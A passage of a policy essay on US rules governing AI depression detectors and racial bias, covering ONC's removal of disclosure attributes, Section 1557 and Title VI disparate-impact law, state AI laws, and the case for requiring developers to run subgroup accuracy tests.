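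In October 2026 ONC issued a final rule that removes the 31 attributes and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians treating patients.

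Those commenters have the better argument about who would read this information. A doctor cannot do much with a confidence interval during an appointment, but a hospital can use one to decide against buying the tool. ONC's reliance on other regulators is also doubtful here. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review. For those tools, the main federal protection left is the ban on discrimination.

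Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, urges them to check for racial bias before they deploy a tool, and supplies a checklist and model contract clauses. Runquist also proposes a lighter approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital system, which may be able to insist on a subgroup test.

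### Discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and clinics. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes both screening tools and algorithms, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so the rule applies to a paper PHQ-9 as well as to a detector.

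The rule sets a general ban on discrimination through such tools and two specific duties. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, or certain other characteristics, as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A detector that reads only a patient's words does not use race as an input, so the specific duties may not apply to it, even if it misses many more depressed Black patients. The general ban still applies, but it does not require a hospital to run a test.

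The rule also puts the burden on hospitals instead of developers. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider a hospital's size and what the developer had told the hospital when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. Once ONC's change takes effect, developers will have to tell hospitals less, so a hospital that knows little about a detector may find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

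Hospitals had to comply with the specific duties by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that changes at HHS had made the department's enforcement plans unclear. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity (HHS, 2026), so the provisions on race and screening tools remain.

It may matter more that HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act on 23 July 2026. Title VI bans racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. HHS's regulations under it used to cover disparate impact, which means a practice that harms one racial group more than another even if nobody intended it. HHS will still treat racial disparities as one kind of evidence that discrimination was intentional.

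Developers rarely mean a detector to work badly for Black patients, so a biased detector is typically a case of disparate impact. HHS has removed disparate impact provisions only from its Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes, so the 2024 Section 1557 rule on screening tools is still in force. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital accused of using a biased detector could now argue that Section 1557 does not cover unintended effects either.

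Patients have little power to enforce these rules themselves. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so they had depended on HHS to act for them. LeadingAge also reports that HHS removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. Its removal could make a lower cut-off for Black patients legally riskier, but it is less likely to affect a subgroup test, which measures accuracy by race without treating any patient differently.

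### State laws

Most state laws on AI and mental health restrict what the software may do but do not require evidence that it works equally well for everyone. Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it barred licensed therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. The law applies to therapy, so it may not stop a family doctor from using a depression detector. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It also gives companies a legal defence if they follow a written safety policy that includes testing before release, but it does not specify testing by race.

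States differ on whether a disparate impact is enough to show unlawful discrimination. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under the law a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. New Jersey rules adopted in December 2025 cover disparate impact, including from automated tools and in places open to the public. A Black patient in New Jersey may therefore have a claim over a biased detector that a patient in Texas would not have.

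Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including in health care. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before its main duties took effect. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order makes it harder for developers to predict which duties will last.

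### Should the law require a subgroup test?

The strongest argument for a legal duty is that developers are in the best position to run the test. A clinic with 1,000 Black patients, 15% of them depressed, has only 150 cases, so it could not reach 246 even if it interviewed everyone. A developer can combine patients from many clinics and give every customer the result. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers argued similarly to the FDA in October 2026. They said technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

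Developers also have little commercial reason to look for missed cases, which rarely lead to complaints. A company that voluntarily runs a subgroup test may find a flaw that its competitors have never looked for in their own tools, and lose sales as a result.

Supporters of disparate-impact rules add that a policy can look neutral and still do harm. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that these rules gave communities a way to challenge such policies. HealthLeaders reports that California's attorney general defended the disclosure requirement on similar grounds and called it one of the most significant federal safeguards on AI in health care.

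Opponents worry about how organisations comply with such rules. HHS argued that liability for disparate impact encouraged organisations to balance results by race to avoid trouble. Research on depression detectors partly supports this concern. When Junias and colleagues penalised a model for differences between groups, it flagged almost everyone and so became equally useless for Black and White participants. A law that required equal sensitivity could reward such a model.

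The objection is much weaker against a duty to measure a tool's accuracy and publish the results. A developer who has to report both sensitivity and specificity for Black patients gains nothing by flagging everyone, because the reported specificity would be zero. Clinics could use the published figures to decide whether the tool was good enough for their patients.

Cost and delay are more serious objections. If each interview cost $200, an assumed figure, 1,640 interviews would cost about $330,000, and a comparison with White patients would roughly double that. A large company could afford this, but a small one might not be able to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Lawmakers could limit both problems by requiring the test only when a tool helps decide who gets an assessment, and by letting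 clinics run the tool in the background until the test results are in.

A disclosure rule can also produce paperwork that changes nothing. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that when ONC first proposed to drop its requirement, it cited a lack of evidence that the information was useful in care. That criticism is fair for a form with 31 entries. A few figures on accuracy among Black patients, with the number of depressed people they are based on, would be shorter and more useful to a hospital choosing between two detectors.

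A developer might also replace its model before researchers could interview 1,640 people to test it. An independent body could solve much of this problem by keeping the recordings, messages and interview results private and running each new version on them. Retesting would then cost little, and developers could not tune their tools to the answers. The body would need participants' consent to keep this sensitive material, and would have to recruit new people every few years as language and habits changed.

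A duty that covered only medical devices would give companies another reason to call their products wellness apps. To avoid this, the law would have to apply to any product that screens people for depression, however the company describes it.
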